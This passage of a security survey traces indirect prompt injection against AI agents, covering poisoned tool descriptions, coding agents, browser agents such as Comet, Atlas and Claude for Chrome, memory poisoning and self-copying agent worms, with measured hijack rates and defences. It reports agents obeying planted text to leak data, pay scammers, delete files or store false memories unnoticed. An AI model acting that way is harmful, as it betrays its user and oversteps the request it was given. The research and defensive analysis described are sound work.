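The success rate depended heavily on the model: it was 49.7% on Amazon's Nova Pro and 0.4% on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Greshake and colleagues' expectation that better models would be easier to hijack was right in 2023, but these results show that it doesn't hold in general. Resistance can also vary between models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the description as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway.

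The choice of framework mattered much less. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time on nine frameworks, a spread that chance could easily explain. Two others did better by accident, Pydantic AI because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked some attacks, and AG2 because it restricts how tools run. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code and found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions in any of the frameworks. They also tried a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions, which caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

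They sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected them all. A framework's maker could argue that it only passes on what the server supplies, and MCP's designers had left enforcement to applications. Nineteen months after Invariant Labs' report, everyone involved could know about the attack and still consider someone else responsible for dealing with it.

### Skills and coding agents

MCP now has an optional extension for skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent how to do a particular kind of work. Malicious commands are harder to spot in a skill than in a tool description. A tool description should only describe what the tool does, so a command to read private files looks out of place there, whereas a skill consists of commands that the user installs for the agent to follow. Separating data from instructions therefore can't protect the user, even in principle. A reviewer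 has to ask who wrote the skill, who can change it later, and what the agent may do while following it.

Attacks on coding agents can do more harm because these agents run programs. In 2023 Copilot only suggested code, and a programmer decided whether to use it. In June 2026 the security company Tenet showed that an outsider could get a coding agent to run malicious code (Muncaster, 2026, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). Many developers use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their software. The credential for submitting reports is public because websites need to send them from visitors' browsers. An outsider could therefore submit a false report, and an agent asked to fix the error might run the attacker's code with all of the developer's access.

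Tenet confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets and had an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent the attack. Tenet, which sells security for agents, promoted it as a new class, but its root cause makes it a new route for indirect injection, since the agent obeyed an outsider's text in a tool result. A reviewer would have found the weakness by asking who could write to the error reports, because Sentry documents the credential as safe to publish, which was a sound decision when only people read the reports.

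### Real attacks and confirmed losses

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far. Tenet's tests involved real organisations, which makes them stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but they don't show that criminals use the method.

By May 2023, Greshake and colleagues knew of users who had put instructions for Bing's chatbot on their personal web pages. In the accounts cited here, evidence of criminal attempts appears three years later. Infosecurity Magazine reported in April 2026 that researchers had found ten injected prompts in the wild. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler.

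In one campaign, attackers used a fake documentation page for a Python library to tell coding agents to fix an error by paying $3 for a licence key. The payment went to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, attackers imitated the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents that the fake site was the authoritative one. Both sets of attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would find their pages, and hid the instructions from human visitors.

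Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent with 26 models. Four made the fraudulent payment. Two others judged the false DeBank site legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

| Capability | Available | First warning | Shown on a real product | First reported abuse |
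|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search assistants and agents that read web pages | 7 February 2023 (Bing) | 23 February 2023 | By 1 March 2023 | Instructions on personal pages by May 2023; criminal campaigns in 2026 |
| ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | Before release, from OpenAI's red teamers | 19 May 2023 | None confirmed |
| MCP tool descriptions | 25 November 2024 | September 2023, for plugins | 1 April 2025 | None confirmed |

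The criminal campaigns probably took so long to appear because attackers had little to gain at first. Bing's chatbot could mislead a user in 2023, but it had no wallet and couldn't run code on the user's computer. Developers had about three years between the first demonstration and the scams that Zscaler found, and they used some of that time to train more resistant models and block particular leaks. But agents still read text from strangers while acting with their users' authority.

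Mascellino names no victim of either campaign, and the four payments came from Zscaler's own agent. This is only weak evidence that nobody lost money, because a developer might not notice a $3 charge for a software licence, or might assume the agent needed it.

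## Attacks that came with control of browsers and computers

A developer who gives an agent tools decides in advance what it can do and can leave out anything too dangerous, as OpenAI did with form submission in its first browsing tool. From late 2024, developers also gave models control of whole computers and web browsers, where a model can do most of what a person could. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes this as making "the model fit the tools", whereas developers had previously built special tools to fit the model.

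### What the model reads and whose authority it has

A model usually controls a computer through screenshots. Software sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with an action, such as moving the cursor a certain number of pixels and clicking. The software performs the action and takes another picture. An agent built into a browser can also read a page's underlying text and code.

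An agent that controls a browser takes everything on the screen as input, including adverts, comments and images from strangers. It may also read text that a person would probably miss. The tests in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* included hostile text in web addresses, tab titles and hidden form fields.

A browser agent acts with the user's access to websites. ChatGPT users had to connect a plugin to their email account before it could read their messages, but a browser is often already logged in to the user's email, bank and workplace accounts. The agent's requests come from the user's own browser, so websites can't easily distinguish them from requests the user chose to make. Srini Devadas, a professor at MIT, said that "if attackers can trick the AI assistant, it is as if you were tricked" (Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*).

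The same-origin policy, a long-standing browser rule, stops a script on one website from reading the user's data on another. It doesn't restrain an agent, because the agent can read one tab and type into another, as the user can.

### Anthropic's release of October 2024

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024, letting developers have Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a computer through its API. The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people generally score 70–75%. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

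Anthropic warned of prompt injection the same day, because Claude would read screenshots from computers connected to the internet, and these might contain an attacker's instructions. Its documentation stated that Claude would sometimes follow commands it found in content even if they conflicted with the user's instructions. The model card, which Willison (2024) quoted the next day, recommended a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer kept apart from the real one), little access to sensitive data, a restricted internet connection and a person to oversee sensitive actions.

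Anthropic released the feature anyway because its models did not yet pose catastrophic risks, and it preferred to face the safety problems of computer use then rather than first add the skill to a much more dangerous model. This is a good argument when developers can solve the problems with practice, but it is weaker for prompt injection, which they had already spent two years trying to fix.

Outsiders demonstrated the attack within two days. On 24 October, *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) showed that an instruction written into a PDF could make the agent delete all the files on a test machine when the user asked for help with the document. Claude identified the first version of the instruction as dangerous and stopped, but it followed a disguised version. Martin called this a confused deputy attack. His employer, HiddenLayer, sells software to detect such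 attacks.

Johann Rehberger, who had stolen email through ChatGPT plugins the year before, had published a second demonstration by 25 October, according to Willison's *ZombAIs* (2024). An attacker could use a web page to make the agent download and run a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Rehberger's own account, also titled *ZombAIs* and published on Embrace The Red, acknowledges that Anthropic had been open about the risk.

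Anthropic had therefore foreseen the attack, and the demonstrations mainly showed how much damage it could do. But prompt injection was already a known class, and Greshake and colleagues had listed images as a delivery route in 2023. Anthropic only had to recognise that screenshots could also contain text written by strangers, which is much easier than predicting a class that nobody has described.

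### Comet and other AI browsers

In 2025 several companies put agents into browsers for ordinary users, who were less likely than developers to run an agent in a virtual machine. One was Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity. In July, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent, found that Comet passed a page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request.

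In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated an attack that anyone who could comment on a Reddit post could carry out. A user asked Comet to summarise a page of comments, one of which contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them and used the user's open Gmail session to give the commenter what they needed to take over the user's Perplexity account. The user saw no request for approval.

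Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity produced a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. It later found that similar attacks still worked. Like AT&T's changes to its tones, each fix stopped only a particular trick.

Brave recommended keeping the user's request separate from page content, checking each proposed action against that request, and asking the user before any sensitive step, such as sending an email. It also questioned why an agent summarising a Reddit discussion should be able to open the user's email. Removing that access would help even when the model is fooled.

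On 21 October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described more cases in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet read text in screenshots that was too faint for a person to notice. Another browser, Fellou, resisted hidden text to some degree but obeyed visible text on a page when the user simply asked it to visit that page. Chaikin and Sahib concluded that the problem was systemic.

### OpenAI's Atlas

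OpenAI launched its own browser, Atlas, on the same day. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned that hidden instructions in a web page or email could make the browser's agent steal data or take actions the user didn't intend, and that OpenAI's safeguards would not stop every attack. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use other programs on the computer. On sensitive sites, such as banks, it was supposed to pause unless the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts.

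The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, gave some credit to that candour and to the logged-out mode, but thought it unfair to make users decide when logging in was safe. When he tested the feature that should pause the agent on sensitive sites, using GitHub and an online bank, Atlas carried on after he switched to another application.

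Nolan reported that users were sharing successful attacks within two days of the launch. In one, a web page used the agent's clicks to replace the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link. The attack apparently needed only a click on an ordinary-looking button, with no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for hostile text could easily miss it.

In December OpenAI updated Atlas after a model trained to find prompt injections discovered new ones. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive because an email in the inbox contained instructions to do so. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to scams and described it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post gave no attack success rate from before or after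 the update, so readers could not tell how much the update had helped.

### Measured hijack rates

In August 2025 Anthropic tested its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, letting the agent act without routine approval. In November it used an adaptive attacker, which combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. For the extension's general release in 2026, professional red teamers supplied stronger attacks.

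| Test | Model | Without the added defences | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 fixed cases | Claude (version not named) | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: adaptive attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026: red teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (defences of November 2025) |
| 2026: red teamers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026: red teamers' attacks | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% |

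The rates from November onwards count only attacks that the model encountered. The defences in the 2026 tests were probes, which scan web content for likely injections before Claude acts on it, and a classifier that blocks actions unrelated to the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says the few successful attacks against Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios.

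Newer models resist these attacks much better, and Opus 5 did so even without the extra defences. But the measured hijacking rate depends heavily on the attacks in the test. With the defences of late 2025, Opus 4.5 was hijacked 1.4% of the time in one test and 16.7% in another. Anthropic also changed how it ran and graded the tests, which may explain some of the difference, but a reader who saw only the first figure would still have been far too confident.

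Low rates also mean less when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% success rate per attempt would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. At 0.3%, that would take about 230 attempts. In practice, a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. Still, thousands of agents might read one hostile comment on a popular page.

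Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* reports that hostile text in an email let its researchers take over a user's accounts on several platforms through Anthropic's browser extension. Zenity had published an analysis of the extension's risks when Anthropic first released it.

### The forged click

All these tests measured whether hostile content could mislead the model. In July 2026 the security company Manifold described a way to misuse Claude for Chrome without misleading the model.

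Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, a small program that adds features to a browser. It had nine built-in tasks that a user could start by clicking a button on Anthropic's website. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The extension didn't check whether a person had clicked the button, so any other extension able to run a script on that website could forge the click and start a task (The Hacker News (2026)).

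By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode, and 9.6 if the user had let Claude act without asking. The attacker could choose only from the nine tasks because Anthropic had restricted what other extensions could request. It did so in May, after the security company LayerX reported a related flaw, ClaudeBleed, in which the extension trusted any script running on Anthropic's website without checking whose it was.

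Manifold classified the forged click as indirect prompt injection, but Anthropic, not the attacker, had written the prompt that Claude followed. The flaw was in ordinary code that accepted a program's click as the user's. This flaw closely resembles cross-site request forgery, which web developers have known about for more than twenty years and in which a website acts on a request without checking that the user meant to send it. The flaw was present whichever Claude model the user chose, so training a model to resist injections could not remove it.

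Unlike prompt injection, this flaw has a reliable fix. Browsers already record whether a click came from a person or a script, and Manifold proposed a one-line check of that record. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The faulty code was still in the version that The Hacker News examined in July.

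The model had made an old mistake more serious. A forged click on a page that shows some help text does little harm, but here it could start an agent with access to the user's email. Hardy's compiler became dangerous in the same way, when its old, correct code gained a new permission. A reviewer would have found the flaw by asking who could start the agent, not only who could write to the prompt.

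Other products had similar weaknesses. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported in *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* that a single extension could hijack the AI features of five products. In November, Weizman described in *ThisBash Escape* how an extension could use Claude's Dispatch feature, which Anthropic is retiring, to run code on the user's computer or on another computer signed in to the same account.

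### Whether the warnings changed the products

For prompt injection, the warnings came before or alongside the products:

| Capability | Available | First warning | Shown on a real product | First reported abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use | 22 October 2024 | At launch, from Anthropic | 24 October 2024 | None confirmed |
| Comet | July 2025 | February 2023, for search assistants | 25 July 2025 | None confirmed |
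| Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | Before release, from Anthropic | Before release, in Anthropic's tests | None confirmed |
| Atlas | 21 October 2025 | At launch, from OpenAI | By 23 October 2025 | None confirmed |

The ordinary flaws in Claude for Chrome took longer to find. LayerX discovered ClaudeBleed in late April 2026, about eight months after the pilot began, although some of the faulty code may have been added during those months.

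Advance warning affected the release of Claude for Chrome. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 users because of prompt injection, blocked financial sites, let users choose which sites Claude could access, and required confirmation for purchases and other risky actions. In November 2025, citing better test results, it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, and later to every paid plan. But developers could use the older computer-use feature throughout the pilot, even though attacks succeeded more often against it than against the extension with its new defences.

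The effect on Atlas is harder to judge. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib says OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations. The limits on the agent do resemble them, but Sahib has an interest in the claim. Willison also noted that OpenAI's earlier agent could already work without the user's logged-in sessions.

Some of the early restrictions have since loosened. OpenAI shut Atlas down within a year (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*) and moved some of its agent features to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension (MediaPost, 2026, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*). By October 2026, ChatGPT's Work mode could download files in a user's open Chrome tabs, which the Atlas agent could not do at launch (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). OpenAI added a Lockdown Mode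 in June for users who want more protection, which turns off live browsing and agent mode (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*).

Anthropic changed its default too. In the generally available extension, Claude carries out actions that a classifier judges safe, and users who want to approve each one must change a setting. This may be no less safe, since people who are constantly asked for approval tend to stop reading the requests. But the classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, so it depends on the user's request being genuine, and the forged click showed that another extension could fake one.

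## Attacks that came with memory

A browser agent normally loses the text it has read when its session ends. Memory saves users from explaining the same things again, but it also lets a stranger's text affect work the user asks for weeks later.

### Kinds of memory

A model retains nothing between sessions by itself. The software around it saves text and puts some of it back into the prompt later. Developers mainly do this in three ways:

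- Notes kept across sessions: short facts or rules, such as the user's preferences. ChatGPT keeps a list of them, and coding agents such as Claude Code keep them in text files.
- Searchable stores of documents: the software finds the items most similar to the user's request and adds them to the prompt.
- Records of past actions: the agent saves earlier requests with the steps it took, and the software supplies the closest matches as worked examples.

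Saved text is much more useful to an attacker if it comes back in every session. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text in several kinds of storage. Text in files that the software always loads reached the model in every later session, while text that the agent had to search for reached it only about half the time. When the text didn't reach the model, it was usually because the agent hadn't searched.

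### What persistence adds

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email that misrepresents the user's wishes and tells an agent to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the instruction as a preference and leak every invoice from then on.

Deleting a hostile source doesn't remove what an agent has already stored from it. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note tells an agent to use a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries. Somebody removes the note, but the agent keeps the rule in memory. When the user later asks for a routine summary, the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The user has little reason to check the summary because they asked for it.

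Saved text can also gain authority. Within a session, the software can label a web page as tool output, even if the label has little effect. Once the agent saves a sentence from that page as a preference, that label may be lost. ChatGPT placed its saved notes in the system prompt, so a stranger's sentence could end up next to OpenAI's instructions.

### The reports on ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024. Willison (2024), in *14th February 2024*, called the design "delightfully simple". The model had a tool for saving notes, the notes appeared in later conversations, and users could view and delete them in the settings.

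In May 2024 Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outside content could use the same tool. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes his tests with a document in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image and a web page. Instructions in the document or the image could make ChatGPT save false memories. ChatGPT at first refused to follow a web page's instructions to save memories, but Rehberger sometimes got around this. An injection could also delete all of a user's memories.

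OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. The decision was understandable, because the model had mishandled some text and the immediate result was a false note in a chatbot. Rehberger objected that an outsider had changed data stored in someone else's account, which affected every later conversation. His view fits the usual definition of integrity in information security, even though the user could delete the false note.

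Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration in June. A web page planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent everything the user typed, and every reply, to an attacker's server, even in new conversations. The data left through image requests, the leak that OpenAI had partly closed in December 2023 by adding a check to the web version only. The Mac app came out later without that check.

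OpenAI rolled memory out to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users at the start of September 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). It fixed the Mac app the same month, and Rehberger presented the attack publicly on 20 September. The fix blocked the image request, but websites and documents could still plant memories, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

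Rehberger's first report came about three months after the feature launched, but the danger was already known. In February 2023, a year before ChatGPT had memory, Greshake and colleagues had made their test chatbot save hostile text for a later session.

### AgentPoison and MINJA

Meanwhile, academic researchers were studying attacks on the other two kinds of memory. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who could add a few records to an agent's searchable store, for example by editing a Wikipedia page that the store draws on. The planted records had no effect until a request contained a particular trigger phrase. The researchers tested the attack on agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records.

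The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but according to its introduction, the store returned the planted records 82% of the time and the whole attack worked 63% of the time. Fewer than one record in a thousand was malicious, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%, so the store's owner would probably not have noticed the attack.

The attack needs write access to the store and a way to get the trigger into someone else's request. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements with an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the answers. The agent writes the misleading record, because it saves its own past work. In the medical example, a later request about one patient returns another patient's data, which could lead to a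 wrong prescription.

Dong and colleagues' attack, MINJA, planted its records 98.2% of the time and then succeeded 76.8% of the time. It depends on all users sharing one memory, as hospital staff might. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker first has to get into the victim's account.

### A memory with genuine records in it

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that these rates were partly due to a nearly empty memory. They repeated the MINJA attack on a health records agent, first with no stored records and then with six genuine ones, two of them about the targeted patient.

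| Model | Injection success, empty memory | Attack success, empty memory | Injection success, six genuine records | Attack success, six genuine records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 62% | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 52.94% | 99.95% | 0% |

Sunil and colleagues give a different explanation for each decline. With GPT-4o-mini, the genuine records competed with the planted ones for a place in the prompt. With Llama, the planted records still reached the prompt, but the model apparently followed the correct examples beside them. Doubling the number of hostile requests from two to four made no significant difference.

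This small experiment used one pair of patients, one question and two fairly weak models, but it shows how much an attack's success rate can depend on a detail of the test. The result probably applies best to records of past actions, where genuine examples can outnumber false ones. A false note that the software loads into every session will be there however many genuine records exist.

### The July 2026 finding

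Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested personal agents that keep notes about their user and read the user's email in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026). Their attacker can send one email and gets no feedback. The attack counts as a success only if the agent saves a false memory without telling the user and later acts on that memory in a new session.

The researchers trained a model to write such emails and tested them on 56 new cases, using a real mail server and inboxes that also held harmless messages. The attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on the agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6. It still worked against several kinds of defence.

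In 2024, Rehberger advised ChatGPT users to watch for the "Memory updated" notice. That advice is less useful when an agent checks the inbox on a schedule while its user is away, and OpenClaw hides its tool activity from the chat by default. If the software itself showed a notice whenever memory changed, users would not have to rely on the model to report the change, but they would probably stop reading the notices if they appeared often.

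*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), another July study, found it difficult to make Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex overwrite their own memory files with outside text. But the paper tested this only in an early exploration, without a model trained for the purpose, so the result doesn't contradict the email study.

Their main experiment began with hostile text already in the files, where a user might have pasted it as part of a configuration shared online. With ten trials of each attack, the average success rate in a single session ranged from 23.3% for GPT-5.2 to 63.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 never followed a planted rule that would have exposed the user's private key. When the researchers repeated that test over several sessions, Opus refused every time but never removed the rule from the file. Haiku had followed the same rule in eight of ten single-session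 trials, so a user who switched to the cheaper model could still have their key exposed.

When the only planted instruction was to install an outdated software package, GPT-5.2 never followed it, but made a different mistake by copying the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace.

### Where the attacks fail

In April 2026 Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting across sessions. Xie and colleagues published one in June, with 486 cases. They split an attack's overall success rate into three parts:

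$$\frac{N_A}{N}=\frac{N_W}{N}\times\frac{N_I}{N_W}\times\frac{N_A}{N_I}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $N_W$ the number in which the agent saved the hostile text, $N_I$ the number in which that text reached the model in a later session, and $N_A$ the number in which the agent then did what the attacker wanted. Across five models, the three rates averaged 77.4%, 86.3% and 64.6%, and overall success averaged 41.9%. (The three averages multiply to slightly more than that because each is an average over models and settings.)

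Two models can have similar overall attack success rates for different reasons. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved the hostile text only 37% of the time but acted on it whenever it came back. Llama-3.1-8B saved it 96.3% of the time and acted on it in 39.6% of the cases where it came back. A developer using GLM-5.1 would do best to protect what goes into memory, while one using Llama-3.1-8B has more to gain from limiting what the agent does with text it retrieves. Four filters designed to detect prompt injection caught at most 14.8% of the attacks when the text first arrived and at most 36.2% when it came back from memory.

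There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Microsoft observed 50 distinct attempts at memory poisoning from 31 companies over 60 days in early 2026, according to Automation Switch's *How AI agent memory gets poisoned*. The count doesn't measure how many succeeded. Gadgil and colleagues also cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign in which malicious skills altered agents' memory files.

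### Stored cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting is an attack on websites that display text from visitors. If a site doesn't neutralise that text, an attacker can include a script in it, and another visitor's browser will run the script as though it were the site's own code. In the reflected form, a request contains the script and the site includes it in the response, so the attacker has to trick each victim into sending that request. In the stored form, the site saves the script, perhaps in a comment, and serves it to everyone who opens the page later.

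Gadgil et al. and Xie et al. both compare poisoned memory with stored cross-site scripting, which web developers had known about for more than twenty years when ChatGPT gained memory. A reviewer who knew that indirect prompt injection worked and asked what would happen if the product saved the injected text could have predicted most of what Rehberger found. The attacker would not need to be present when the harm occurred, and taking down the original page would not stop the attack.

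The precedent is less useful for details. A website returns a stored script unchanged and a browser runs it every time, whereas an agent may summarise hostile text, merge it with other notes or ignore it. Yang and colleagues therefore had to look for reworded and partial copies as well as exact ones, and for copies that the agent made in later sessions. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees. The web's remedy doesn't transfer either, because it relies on converting the characters that mark a script into harmless ones before the site displays a comment, and no such conversion exists for a sentence in English.

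### A new class or a delay

MITRE's list of weaknesses has a single entry for both stored and reflected cross-site scripting because they share a root cause. By the same reasoning, an instruction planted in memory is prompt injection with a delay, since the model follows it for the same reason it would follow an instruction on a web page. Xie and colleagues treat persistence as a separate dimension, so direct and indirect injections can each last for one session or many.

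*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) treats poisoned memory and three other attacks from July 2026 as a single flaw. That grouping is too broad, because one of the four, the forged click in Claude for Chrome, needed no injected text.

Attacks on memory arguably form a separate class. OWASP's list for agents has its own entry for poisoned memory, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies nine structural weaknesses behind such attacks, some of them in the agent's design rather than the model. Some poisoned memories also contain no instruction. In Xie and colleagues' tests, attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attacks meant to change an action and 6.8% for those meant to change a preference. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still rely on a false fact. But planting false facts is data poisoning, which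 the Stanford researchers had listed in 2021, although they applied it to training.

Memory therefore seems to have extended two known classes instead of creating a third. Saving text without recording who wrote it was an ordinary design fault, and memory made it more serious. Developers can fix it by storing the source with each entry. A user could then delete everything that came from one email, and the software could keep outside text out of the notes it always loads. This is harder when an agent combines several sources in one summary. The cautious rule is to trust the summary no more than its least trusted source, but then much of what a useful assistant remembers would count as untrusted.

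## Attacks that came with communication between agents

An assistant that saves an email containing a stranger's instructions can harm its own user for weeks. If it also writes to other people's assistants, it can pass those instructions on to them. Researchers demonstrated this danger in early 2024, before companies had connected many agents to one another.

### When one agent's output is another's input

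*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorts an agent's communication by whether it is with its user, with other agents, or with its environment, such as tools and data. MCP covers communication with tools and data. In April 2025, Google proposed the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) for communication between agents, and companies including Microsoft and PayPal soon supported it. In the survey's example, a user asks for a trip, and the user's agent arranges it with the agents of a hotel and a train company.

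Suppose the hotel's agent reads a customer review containing hostile instructions and repeats them in its reply to the user's agent. The user's agent receives the reply as a message from a business partner, and a check on the sender would pass because the hotel's agent did send it. The user's agent may then copy the instructions into its message to the train company. Each agent has only done its job of reading one message and writing another, so each agent's log may look normal on its own.

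Wibowo and Polyzos distinguish closed systems, whose agents work under unified control, from open networks, where agents from different developers interact. The operator of a closed system can trace a bad instruction back through its own logs, but in an open network probably nobody can see the whole chain.

Kong and colleagues list private data leaks, impersonation and overload among the risks of communication between agents. They also attacked systems built on MCP and A2A, and found that an attacker could do severe damage with little effort. Impersonation and overload can happen on any network, but an instruction can spread from agent to agent only if the agents obey it and repeat it.

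### A million simulated agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this kind of spread with up to one million agents. They all ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text, but each had its own name and personality. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album of recent images and asked a question about it. The other answered and saved the picture in its own album.

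The researchers altered a single image to make agents produce harmful questions and answers, then put it in one agent's album. The agents passed it to each other in their routine chats. After 27 to 31 rounds, it had affected almost every agent, with no further action by the attacker.

Gu and colleagues modelled the spread as one would model an infectious disease. Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the image, $\beta$ the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks a question, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then

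$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2}-\gamma c$$

The first term counts new carriers. The chance that a carrier questions an agent without the image is $c(1-c)$, which is divided by two because there are half as many chats as agents. The second term counts agents that lose the image when newer pictures push it out of the album, so a longer memory slows recovery.

If $\beta$ is greater than $2\gamma$, the share of carriers settles at $1-2\gamma/\beta$. For example, if agents have an 80% chance of passing the image on and a 10% chance of losing it, three quarters of them end up carrying it. If $\beta$ is no greater than $2\gamma$, the infection dies out. Gu and colleagues offered this condition as a test for defences, but left open how to design a practical defence that meets it.

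Size gives a network little protection, because the number of rounds an infection needs to spread through it grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If every contact infected and no agent recovered, reaching a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

The equation also implies that making models more resistant would not be enough. If agents never lose the hostile item, $\gamma$ is zero, and the infection eventually reaches every agent at any infection rate above zero. A lower rate only slows the spread. Developers would also need a way to remove hostile material from memory.

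The simulation favoured the attacker, though. All the agents shared a model, so one image could work on every agent, and random pairing mixes agents far more thoroughly than most real work would.

### Email that copies itself

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, March 2024) described a computer worm made of ordinary text, named Morris-II after the Morris worm of 1988. The attacker only has to send an email containing the text. The recipient's assistant stores the email with the rest of the mail and later retrieves it as background for a new message. The hostile text makes the model copy that text into the new message, along with private details from the user's other mail. The next recipient's assistant stores that message in turn.

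In 2023, Greshake and colleagues' test chatbot had already forwarded an attacker's email to the user's contacts. Cohen and colleagues measured how far such a message could travel. In the current version of their paper, they used 2,000 emails from the mailboxes of 20 employees of Enron, a failed energy company whose mail researchers can study freely.

With 20 emails as background, the attack worked about one time in five when the assistant replied to a message or expanded a draft. An infected assistant would therefore infect a new one about once every five emails. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote a message from a subject line alone, because it retrieved the hostile email less often.

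Cohen and colleagues also passed the text along chains of 20 mailboxes. It copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh mailbox, and between 40% and 80% of the time by the twentieth, depending on how much background the model received. The rate at the twentieth mailbox also varied by model, and was close to 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These chain figures assume that every assistant retrieved the hostile email. Retrieval was far from certain in the other test, so a real chain would advance more slowly. The researchers also built the assistant themselves to avoid releasing a worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the study as proof that the attack is feasible, not as evidence of a worm on public email systems.

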